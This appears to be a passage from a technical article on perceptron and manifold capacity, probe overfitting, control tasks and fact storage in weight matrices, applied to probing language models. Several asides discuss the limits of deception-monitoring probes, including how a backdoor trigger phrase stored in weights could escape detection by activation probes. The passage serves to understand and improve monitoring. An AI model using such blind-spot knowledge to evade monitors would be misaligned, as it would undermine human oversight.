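For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n randomly chosen weight vectors all sort the examples. Averaged over the examples, this probability depends only on how similar the n vectors are to each other. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that every pair has the same overlap q = w₁·w₂/N, which is called replica symmetry. The non-rigorous step is to extend the resulting formula from whole numbers down to n = 0.

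The overlap q is the order parameter here. It measures how similar two typical solutions are. Without any examples it is 0, as for any two random vectors in high dimensions. As the load grows, the solutions crowd into a smaller region and q rises smoothly. It reaches 1 at the capacity, where only a single direction is left. Taking q to 1 in the equations gives Gardner's formula:

1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t + κ)²

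Here Dt is the standard Gaussian measure, so the integral is an average over a normally distributed t.

A weight vector chosen without looking at the labels gives each example a normally distributed score. The integral in this formula is the average squared amount by which the scores fall short of κ, with examples that already meet the margin counting as zero. The formula requires the total over all P examples to be at most N. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) derives the same comparison rigorously, with the square roots of this total and of N appearing as the lengths of two random vectors.

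With κ = 0, half of the examples start on the wrong side and the average squared shortfall is 1/2, which gives α_c = 2, in agreement with Cover. With κ = 1 the integral is 1.92, so the capacity drops to 0.52:

| Required margin κ | Capacity α_c | Examples at N = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | about 3,940 |
| 1 | 0.52 | about 2,130 |
| 2 | 0.20 | about 820 |

At this width, a margin of 1 only requires a cosine of at least 1/64 between w and each example (after reversing the examples labeled −1). That is the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

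For a Hopfield network, a capacity of 2 means that suitable weights could keep up to 2N random patterns stable, about 14 times the Hebbian limit. The two limits are not fully comparable, because a pattern stored without a margin may not recover from even slight damage. Stojnic notes that one often requires a positive κ for this reason. The best weights are also generally not symmetric, so the network is not guaranteed to settle.

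In 2003, Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for margins of zero or more, and Stojnic later gave a simpler proof. If κ is negative, so that examples may lie slightly on the wrong side, Stojnic's argument still shows that the capacity cannot exceed the formula's value, but no longer shows that it reaches that value.

### Rare positives and binary weights

A monitor for deception would probably see far more honest text than deceptive text. Suppose that only a fraction f of the random labels is positive, and that the perceptron can adjust its cut-off. It then helps to set the cut-off so high that nearly all negative examples fall below it without any correction. This takes a cut-off of about √(2|ln f|). Each positive example then uses up about 2|ln f| of the budget, and there are fP of them, so for small f

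α_c ≈ 1/(2f|ln f|)

The capacity therefore scales as 1/(f|ln f|), but the factor of 1/2 is accurate only for extremely small f. Solving Gardner's equation numerically for f = 0.01 gives a capacity of about 19 examples per input. With 4,096 inputs, the perceptron could sort roughly 79,000 examples, about 790 of them positive.

The information stored per weight does not grow, much as with sparse patterns in a Hopfield network. A balanced random label carries one bit, so a capacity of 2 corresponds to two bits per weight. At f = 0.01, a label carries only 0.08 bits, and the capacity there corresponds to about 1.6 bits per weight.

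Restricting the weights lowers the capacity. If every weight has to be +1 or −1, there are only 2ᴺ weight vectors. Each random label rules out half of them on average, so a load above 1 is impossible. Gardner and Derrida's method of taking q to 1 gives 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds this limit. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead calculated the load at which the expected logarithm of the number of solutions reaches zero. They obtained about 0.83, or 3,400 examples for N = 4,096. The last solutions disappear while q is still below 1, so q approaching 1 does not always mark the capacity. Jian Ding and Nike Sun later proved that the capacity is at least this large, and Brice Huang proved in 2024 that it is no larger. Both proofs assume that certain explicit functions have their maximum where numerical calculations place it.

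### Above the capacity

When no weight vector sorts all the examples correctly, we can look for the vector that makes the fewest errors. In terms of the budget, this means giving up on the examples with the largest shortfalls. The replica-symmetric version of the calculation gives a minimum error rate of about 3% at a load of 3 and 6% at a load of 4. Although the chance of perfect sorting falls abruptly from 1 to 0 at a load of 2, the minimum error rate rises continuously from zero, whereas the error rate of a Hopfield network jumps when the network is overloaded.

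These error rates are approximate because replica symmetry fails above the capacity. A single typical overlap no longer describes the best weight vectors, so the calculation needs Giorgio Parisi's theory of replica symmetry breaking, in which the overlaps form a hierarchy. Györgyi applies this theory to a single perceptron in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*. The error rate differs only slightly from the replica-symmetric estimate, but the distribution of overlaps changes considerably. Györgyi also notes that finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Training will usually end with more errors than the minimum.

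### What a probe can memorise

None of the works above discusses monitoring, but Cover's theorem applies to any linear readout. It limits the number of examples per readout and says nothing about the number of readouts. Ten thousand probes can use the same 4,096 activations, each with its own weights and its own capacity of about 8,192 random labels. For a set of 4,096 examples in general position, there is a probe for every one of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible labelings. The perceptron therefore puts no ceiling on the number of concepts in a layer. (Most of those labelings don't correspond to any concept, of course, and the theorem doesn't address whether the probes would work on new inputs.)

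The theorem shows how little a probe's accuracy on its own training data can prove. Suppose a researcher records the activations for 8,000 statements, flips a coin to decide whether to label each one a lie, and trains a probe on those labels. There is about a 98% chance that some probe fits every label. In *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) likewise conclude that, in data analysis generally, zero training error on fewer than 2N examples is no evidence of structure. Above 2N, a perfect fit is very unlikely to come from memorising random labels, so it shows that the labels and activations are related in some way. But even above 2N, a probe can fit random labels with few errors, so 97% training accuracy on 12,000 examples would still be weak evidence.

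Cover's count applies even though real activations are correlated, because it requires only that the examples be in general position. If correlations confine the activations to fewer dimensions, that smaller number replaces N. Correlations can also make some labelings separable only by a tiny margin. Most training methods penalise large weights, which has a similar effect to requiring a margin, so a probe trained in the usual way may memorise less than the theorem allows.

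Two common situations make the problem worse. The first is when positives are rare. With 1% of the labels positive, a probe could memorise about 79,000 examples instead of 8,192. The second is when the probe's inputs are selected to fit the labels. Some researchers use sparse probes, which read only a few activations, partly in the hope of reducing overfitting. If a probe reads 41 of the 4,096 activations, chosen at random, Cover's limit is 82 examples. Xu and colleagues show that the limit is higher if the activations are chosen to best fit the labels. Counting the possible selections gives an upper bound of about 530 in this example. Their own estimates of the limit rely on replica symmetry, which fails in this range, but in simulations with up to 256 inputs, a simple search algorithm also exceeded Cover's limit.

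Even if the labels follow a linear rule, a perfect fit to the training data may not determine that rule. Cover called a new example ambiguous if some of the boundaries that sort the training data correctly put it on one side and some put it on the other. For a randomly chosen separable labeling, nearly every new example is ambiguous up to a load of 2. Above that, the ambiguous share is 1/(α − 1), which falls to a tenth at a load of 11, or about 45,000 examples at this width. Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice. Examples of a category tend to cluster, and training tends to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. The theory of perceptron capacity has since accounted for clustering by replacing single points with clouds of activations. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study how networks learn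 categories.

### Held-out tests and control tasks

The basic remedy is to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. If the labels are coin flips, the expected accuracy on new examples is 50%, however well the probe fits the training examples. With 1,000 independent test examples, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 55% would be hard to explain by chance.

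However, a held-out test works only if the test examples are really new. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated the problem on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from its activations. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and remembering their labels.

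On sentences outside the training set, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Control accuracy was so high because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the second probe's high accuracy is much weaker evidence of what the activations encode. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

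Later work has questioned how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it makes a word such as "love" either always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on the control task, although a different test had pointed the other way. That paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Although the labels are random, the activations do encode which word is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the labels with the help of the activations, which takes into account both the probe's accuracy and how hard it is to learn. Selectivity is probably best treated as a warning sign. *Understanding AI from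 the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly says that if selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

An experiment on LLaMA 3.1 8B uses both precautions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, let the model reason step by step and recorded its activations at every word or word fragment. They copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled the activation by whether that run gave the right answer. They used a linear probe to predict this label.

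A typical task with 250 questions yields about 46,000 labeled activations, far more than 8,192, but those from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore kept all activations from a question in the same split, so that they never tested a probe on a chain used to train it. Early positions in a chain also succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might use position to predict success. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and another gave each position a fixed random label. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the shuffled labels and 0.62 for the fixed random ones.

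This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the label beyond their position in the chain, but it doesn't show that the probes found a single general concept. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC fell to 0.66. A held-out test measures only whether a probe works on data like its training data. This limit matters especially for deception probes, because researchers usually have to train them on staged examples of lying.

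The same experiment shows that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to a concept's direction. Retraining each probe on different subsets of the questions produced weight vectors whose least similar pair typically had a cosine of 0.82. The difference between the average activations of the two classes was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.99. It also pointed in a very different direction from the weights, because a probe can use some of its weights just to cancel noise.

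## Categories as clouds of points: the capacity of object manifolds

Cover and Gardner gave each example its own label, but a concept covers many inputs. Each French sentence has its own activations, and a readout for French has to put all of them on the same side of its boundary, so it has to classify whole clouds of points. Researchers in this field call such a cloud a manifold, even if it is a finite set of recorded activations.

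Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended Gardner's calculation from individual examples to clouds of points, where each cloud represents a category. There are P clouds in N dimensions, and each cloud has a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, that applies to all its points. A weight vector w sorts the clouds if, for every point x in every cloud, w·x has the same sign as the cloud's label. The manifold capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which such a weight vector almost always exists. Although a cloud can contain infinitely many points, the number of clouds that one weight vector can sort grows in proportion to N.

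Suppose that each cloud extends without limit in D directions, so that it is a line for D = 1 and a plane for D = 2. If w had any component along one of these directions, moving far enough along it would change the sign of w·x. The readout must therefore be perpendicular to all D directions of all P clouds, which uses up PD of the N dimensions. In the remaining N − PD dimensions each cloud shrinks to a single point, and a perceptron can sort two points per dimension. This gives

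P = 2(N − PD), or α = 2/(1 + 2D)

The capacity is 2 for points, 2/3 for lines and 2/5 for planes. For bounded clouds that span D dimensions, it lies between 2/(1 + 2D) and 2. When D = 100, that range is 0.01 to 2, so the capacity depends heavily on the size and shape of the clouds.

### Radius and dimension

In Gardner's formula, each example contributes the squared amount by which its score falls short, and these contributions can total at most N. A cloud contributes the smallest squared change in scores that brings all of its points to the right side. The best weight vector is a weighted sum of P anchor points, one per cloud, each lying in its cloud or between the cloud's points. A cloud's anchor point shifts when the other clouds move or change labels, because the boundary then approaches the cloud from a different side.

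Chung and colleagues use these shifting anchor points to define two measures:

- The radius R is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the cloud's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.
- The dimension is the average of (t·s)². Here s is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point, and t is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, one for each of the cloud's D directions, which represents the influence of the other clouds.

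For a ball, s always points opposite to t, so the effective dimension is the average squared length of t, which is D. Other shapes can have an effective dimension much lower than the number of directions they span. A small cloud with 200 corners, two on each of 100 axes, has an effective dimension below 10, because its anchor point is nearly always a corner. From here on, D stands for the effective dimension.

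A random weight vector gives a cloud's centre a score of typical size 1. The cloud's worst point scores lower by about R√D, since the weights have D components of typical size 1 along the cloud's directions and the point can lie a distance R against them. Sorting the whole cloud is thus roughly like sorting its centre with a margin of R√D. After a correction for the anchor point's greater distance from the origin, the capacity is approximately Gardner's value for single points with margin

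κ = R√D / √(1 + R²)

The approximation works well for dimensions above about 5. It gives the following values, alongside the exact ones for points, lines and planes:

| Clouds | Capacity α | Number at N = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single points | 2 | 8,192 |
| unbounded lines | 2/3 | about 2,730 |
| unbounded planes | 2/5 | about 1,640 |
| R = 0.2, D = 25 | 0.53 | about 2,200 |
| R = 0.8, D = 20 | 0.114 | about 465 |
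| R = 1.4, D = 80 | 0.0185 | about 76 |

As with single examples, these limits apply to each readout separately.

For given clouds, the threshold in P is sharp in the large-system limit. But as the clouds grow, the capacity falls smoothly, mostly around R = 1/√D. If training slowly spreads out a model's categories, the maximum P should therefore fall slowly too, although perfect sorting could still disappear abruptly once that maximum drops below the number of categories.

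Cloud size also limits how much rare positives raise the capacity. For single points, the capacity grows as 1/(f|ln f|) when only a fraction f of the labels is positive. Chung and colleagues show that clouds get this benefit only while fR² is well below 1. When fR² is large, the capacity stays near 1/D however rare the positives are, where D here is the full number of directions that the cloud spans. With f = 0.01, the radius R has to be well below 10. Language models should easily meet this condition if they resemble the vision networks in which researchers have measured R.

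### What training does to the clouds

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured capacity in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three networks that classify photographs. They repeatedly drew 50 categories from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and recorded how each layer responded to the images. One version used all of the roughly 1,000 images per category, and another used only the 10% with the highest scores.

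For these high-scoring images, the clouds had a mean dimension of more than 80 in AlexNet's early layers but about 20 in its last feature layer. The mean radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. These are the values in the last two rows of the table, so under the approximation, capacity rises about sixfold. The true increase may be larger, because correlations between the clouds' centres also fell and the approximation ignores them.

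Cohen and colleagues used two controls to interpret the increase. In the first, they shuffled the images among the categories. A cloud of M unrelated points counts as M separate examples, so its capacity is 2/M, or 0.02 for 100 images. The capacity of the real categories rose from near this floor at the pixel level to roughly ten times that value by the end of the network. In the second, they gave the network random weights. Capacity then hardly improved from layer to layer, so training must have produced most of the separation. The capacities they found by directly searching for separating boundaries also agreed well with the theory, even though the theory assumes randomly placed clouds and real ones are not.

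Capacity can also show changes that accuracy does not. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories, and varied how strongly the inner layers changed relative to the final readout. Test accuracy improved even when the inner layers changed very little, while capacity rose more when the inner layers learned more. They also proved that, for a two-layer network after a single training step, both capacity and accuracy increase with the learning rate.

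Linear probes fitted to the hundred categories of a different dataset, CIFAR-100, became more accurate as feature learning increased, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the extreme end. The capacity for these new categories also dropped, while accuracy on the original ten remained high.

In a follow-up study, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the clouds of the known categories can be used to predict this failure. They compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 image-classifier architectures. They predicted that new categories would be easier to read from the weights with the higher-dimensional, less compressed clouds. This was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas choosing the weights with the better ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The method did not carry over to distorted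 images of the known categories, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

The study did not test language models, but if they behave similarly, very clean separation of the categories a model was trained to separate could be a bad sign for a monitor, because a monitor often has to read concepts the model was never trained to label.

### Capacity and probe accuracy in language models

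*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, RoBERTa, the first GPT and other early language models. Each cloud contained 50 words with the same tag, such as a part of speech. Over 50 updates, fine-tuning BERT to label parts of speech raised the capacity from 0.09 to 0.24 and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.04 to 0.87.

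Before fine-tuning, however, BERT's capacity for parts of speech fell from layer to layer when the word was visible in the input, although earlier work had found that linear probes became more accurate. Mamou and colleagues reproduced the probe result when they trained probes on 80% of the data. When they trained on only 10%, probe accuracy fell across the layers, as capacity did. They attribute this to later layers mixing the clouds overall but separating different uses of the same word, such as "cut" as a noun and as a verb. A probe presumably needs many examples to learn such distinctions word by word.

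For a concept that is either present or absent, capacity can be defined using the actual labels instead of random ones. One projects the activations onto a random subspace and finds the number of dimensions N* at which a linear boundary separates the two classes about half the time. The capacity is 2/N*. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses N*, which it calls the critical dimension, to follow representations during training.

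Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this version on Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. The model worked through 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 parts to evaluate in a fixed order. For any one part, Chun and colleagues divided the 256 activations at a given stage of the written solution into those for which the part was true and those for which it was false. (If the activations were unrelated and the labels random, Cover's count would put N* at about 128.)

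The capacity for each part rose sharply just before the model wrote that part's value, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again when the model needed the value for a later part. Linear probes, by contrast, stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two parts. Chun and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in two other models on the logic task, and in a task about applicants' eligibility written in ordinary prose. They suggest that the model keeps old results but only makes the few it currently needs easy to read.

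The two measures can give different results because a probe can be fitted to the one direction, among all the dimensions, that separates the categories. For example, two clouds may have a narrow gap along one direction and vary widely along all the others. The right probe separates them perfectly, but a random projection mixes the gap with the rest of the variation, so the capacity is low. A concept with low capacity may therefore still be readable. The measured capacity can also depend heavily on where in the text it is measured.

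The model's answers can also be a poor guide to how well its activations separate a category. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences after five worked examples. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples, but the capacity in the final layer barely changed. They conclude that the activations separated the categories but the model's output stage failed to use that separation. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, since a probe can use the separation even when the model's output doesn't.

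### Measuring a category before choosing a probe

None of the capacity studies applies the measure to monitoring, but the two-class version seems well suited to an early check. A researcher could record every layer's activations on honest and deceptive text, then find the layer with the smallest N*. A small N* means the difference shows up in most random projections of the activations, so many different probes should find it. A rise in N* after further training would be a reason to retest an existing probe. The calculation also requires no choices about how to train a classifier. A held-out test is still needed, because N* describes only the examples used to compute it.

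The capacity for random labels is less suitable because it could be low even for a category that is easy to monitor. Cohen and colleagues note that correlated centres lower this capacity, although clustering may help with a particular task. Suppose that activations for various kinds of lies are close together and far from those for honest statements. One readout could then easily separate lies from honest statements, but random labels would also require it to separate some kinds of lies from others, which is much harder.

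A more serious problem with both versions is that the result depends on which examples define the category. Cohen and colleagues got a lower capacity when they used all the images in a category than when they used only the top-scoring tenth. Mamou and colleagues found that BERT's capacity for parts of speech fell across layers for randomly chosen words but rose for words with several possible tags. The choice of negative examples matters too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses a different measure of separation, which tracks entropy across a language model's layers to detect harmful prompts. It reports that harmful prompts were less separated from safe prompts on sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story, than from routine requests.

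Capacity is especially sensitive to such borderline cases because it requires every point to be classified correctly. The anchor points tend to lie at the edge of a cloud, so a few unusual or mislabeled examples can change the result more than hundreds of typical ones. A dataset of obvious lies and clearly honest statements leaves out the borderline cases, so it would probably make deception look easier to separate from honesty than it is in use.

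## Facts in a weight matrix: a capacity calculation from 2026

A probe gives one yes-or-no answer, whereas recalling a fact means picking one answer out of many. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model has to score "Paris" above every other word in its vocabulary. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) calculates how many such facts a single weight matrix can store.

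Each of p facts pairs a subject vector eᵢ with an answer vector uᵢ. Both are lists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. A matrix W with d² weights turns eᵢ into Weᵢ, and the score of any answer uⱼ is the inner product uⱼ·Weᵢ. The matrix stores the fact if the right answer uᵢ scores higher than the other p − 1 answers. The capacity is the largest p for which one matrix can store all p facts at once. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already proved that it grows in proportion to the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. Giorlandino and colleagues found the exact relation for large matrices:

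p ln p = d²/2

For d = 4,096 this gives about 630,000 facts, or one for every 27 weights. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights and raises the capacity about 3.6-fold.

### Why a fact takes 2 ln p weights

The perceptron results quickly show where the formula comes from. A score is a sum of d² products, each multiplying an entry of the answer vector by an entry of the subject vector, weighted by the entries of W. Each fact is therefore an example for a perceptron with d² weights. The right answer has to beat every wrong answer, which reduces the capacity from the 2d² it would be if the right answer only had to score above zero. If we scale W so that wrong answers have scores of typical size 1, the highest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p), or 5.2 for 630,000 answers, so the right answer needs a margin κ of that size. For large margins, Gardner's formula gives about 1/κ² examples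 per weight, so p is about d²/(2 ln p).

This is only a shortcut, because Gardner's calculation requires independent examples and the facts share their answers. Any change to W that raises the score of "Paris" for one subject also changes its score for all the others.

Giorlandino and colleagues got around this with a "decoupled" version of the problem, in which every subject has its own independent set of competing answers. For any fixed W, each of a subject's p answers is then equally likely to score highest, so the chance that W stores all the facts is exactly (1/p)ᵖ, or exp(−p ln p). Since W has d² adjustable weights, this suggests that the limit lies where p ln p is some multiple of d². They found the multiple by using the replica method to average the logarithm of the fraction of matrices that store every fact. As with the perceptron, the order parameter q is the overlap between two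 typical solutions. It rises to 1 as p ln p/d² approaches 1/2, and beyond that no solutions remain.

Several steps of this calculation are heuristic. It treats the scores as normally distributed, with a covariance that depends only on the average overlap between solutions. It also uses the replica method and assumes replica symmetry, which is fairly safe here because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The step from the decoupled problem back to the original one was a conjecture based mainly on simulations.

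Proofs have since confirmed the capacity itself. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) independently conjectured the same threshold, then proved it for the original problem in an August 2026 revision. To show that no matrix can store more, they found positive multipliers that make the weighted sum of the matrices (uᵢ − uⱼ)eᵢᵀ zero. A matrix W that stored every fact would have a positive inner product with each of these matrices, and therefore with their weighted sum, which is impossible because that sum is zero. Giorlandino and colleagues later proved the threshold for the decoupled problem, starting from a draft by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5.

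The proof also covers two linear layers with a narrower layer between them. If the inner layer is a quarter as wide, the number of weights halves, but the limit on p ln p/d² falls only from 0.50 to about 0.31. In this case the original problem can reach the limit, but nobody has proved that higher values are impossible.

### Hebbian storage, simulations and overload

The Hebbian rule, which here sums the matrices uᵢeᵢᵀ, can store only p facts, where p ln p = d²/8. For d = 4,096, p is about 174,000. Right answers score 1 on average, but both right and wrong scores fluctuate by about √p/d. The difference between a right and a wrong score has mean 1 and variance 2p/d², so the wrong answer scores higher with probability roughly exp(−d²/(4p)). About p² such comparisons must all come out right, so d² must exceed 8p ln p.

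The best matrix instead gives all the right answers nearly the same score, just above the highest wrong one. Barnfield and colleagues showed that this takes only a small correction to the Hebbian rule, which, between the two limits, already recalls nearly all of the facts. They applied the rule to most of the coordinates and used a small reserved block to raise the scores of the few facts that failed. The Hebbian rule's capacity is therefore much closer to the best possible here than in a Hopfield network, where the best weights can hold about 14 times as many patterns as the Hebbian rule.

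To check the theory, Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent and searched for the largest number of facts each could learn without error. They used widths from 24 to 512 for the original problem and up to 128 for the decoupled one, which needs far more memory. At the largest width they could compare, the two capacities agreed within the error bars. The trained matrices also had similar singular values and score distributions.

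The measured limits on p ln p/d² were all above 1/2 and fell only slowly as width increased. A straight-line fit to the four largest widths extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01, which agrees with the predicted 1/2. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula, d² = p(2 ln p − 3 ln ln p), which matches their own simulations well. For d = 4,096 it gives about 860,000 facts, so the simple formula may be about a quarter too low at the width of a real layer.

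A matrix with too many facts for perfect recall can still rank the right answers close to the top. Barnfield and colleagues calculated how many facts a matrix can store if each right answer only has to beat the average score of the strongest wrong ones. Gardner's formula again gives the limit, with d² weights and that average as the margin. If "the strongest" means the top 1%, the margin is 2.67 and the limit is 0.12d², or about 2 million facts for d = 4,096. A matrix with three times as many facts as it could recall perfectly could therefore still place nearly every right answer in the top 1%, among some 20,000 candidates. A list that long is of little use as a final answer but might help if later layers can narrow it down.

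### Bits per parameter in trained transformers

Measurements on transformers count bits instead of facts. Picking one of p answers takes log₂ p bits, so at capacity the best matrix stores 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per weight. The Hebbian rule stores 0.18. (With the conjectured correction, the best matrix would store about 1 bit per weight at d = 4,096.)

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which together amount to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, presenting each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. They used the probabilities that each model assigned to the correct names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.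 The best models of every size reached about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

That figure was for ideal conditions, and it dropped to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact was presented only 100 times. With the same 100 presentations, making seven-eighths of the training text junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a further factor of 20, although marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test with models that run the same layers several times. These models also stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra computation did not increase capacity.

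Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, with no patterns to help predict them. The amount memorised per string is 704 bits minus the length of the shortest code for it based on the model's predictions. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision; the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Morris and colleagues call their measurements lower bounds because training may not find the best weights.

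They also trained models on real text. Performance on new text began to improve only once the dataset held more information than the model could memorise. They suggest that such a model has to share information between examples, much as an overloaded Hopfield network can come to store the features its examples have in common.

Later measurements also found that capacity grows in proportion to parameters, but with different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data design with another family of small transformers and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. An adapter on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and its true capacity may be higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*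 (2026) combines the two older results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which looks too narrow for small models trained under other conditions.

| Store | Data | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One matrix, Hebbian rule (theory) | random facts | 0.18 |
| One matrix, best weights (theory) | random facts | 0.72 |
| Transformers, 2024 | biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 |
| Transformers, 2024 | biographies, 100 presentations | 1 |
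| Transformers, 2025 | random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Transformers, 2026 | random data | 0.78 |
| Adapter, 2026 | random strings | at least 2.00 |

The theoretical values are of the same order as the measured ones, but the comparison is loose because the theory covers one linear matrix with fixed random vectors, while a transformer has many nonlinear layers and learns its vectors. The more robust agreement is that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues also proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for a one-layer transformer, and showed that it can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP, the block that processes each position separately. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's observation that models without MLPs still came close to 2 bits per parameter.

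High capacity does not guarantee that the rest of the model can use the facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports a trade-off between how much an MLP stores and how usable it is inside a transformer. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives explicit weights for MLPs that reach the best possible scaling and still work inside transformers. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can also reach the best scaling if the input sequences are short.

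### Weights and activations as stores

The 630,000 facts in a matrix of width 4,096 remain stored whatever the model is processing. The layer's activations are only 4,096 numbers, which change with every word and encode what is relevant at that point. When the matrix receives the vector for the Eiffel Tower, its output identifies one answer among 630,000. Specifying that answer takes about 19 bits, while the whole matrix holds about 12 million bits.

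Noise differs between recalling stored facts and reading active concepts. Under the Hebbian rule, all p stored facts disturb every recall, but they share d² weights, so the variance is p/d², or about 0.04 at capacity. When a probe reads one of k active concepts, the variance is about k/d. If we mistook the 630,000 facts for concepts that the layer could hold active together, k/d would be about 153. The typical error would be 12 times as large as the signal, and no probe could read anything. It would also be a mistake to apply the limit on active concepts to stored facts. With 1,000 concepts active, the typical error is already half the signal, but this doesn't mean that the matrix can store only a few hundred facts.

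Both limits apply when a model recalls several facts at once. Suppose the input to a full matrix is the sum of two subject vectors. Each right answer still scores about 1, but the combined noise from the two subjects raises the highest wrong score from about 1 to √2, above both right answers. By the same estimate, recalling ten facts at once requires d² to be ten times as large for a given p ln p, so a matrix of width 4,096 could store only about 75,000 facts.

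None of these works discusses monitoring, but the distinction suggests a limit on what probes can find. A model may have stored a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour but show no trace of it in its activations on ordinary text. A probe could detect the phrase only on inputs that make the model recall it. Adding layers of the same width would let a model store more facts, but each layer would still have only 4,096 numbers to represent everything active at a given point in the text.

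## Reading every concept at once: the price of a linear probe

The estimate that interference has variance k/d assumed that a linear probe reads each concept. Garg and colleagues worked out how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all its concepts, and how much narrower it could be with a more flexible decoder.

They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that h is a weighted sum of directions, h = Az, where z lists the concept values and the columns of the matrix A are the directions. Linear accessibility means that every concept i has a fixed probe bᵢ whose reading bᵢ·h differs from the true value zᵢ by less than ε on every input with at most k active concepts. Researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible".

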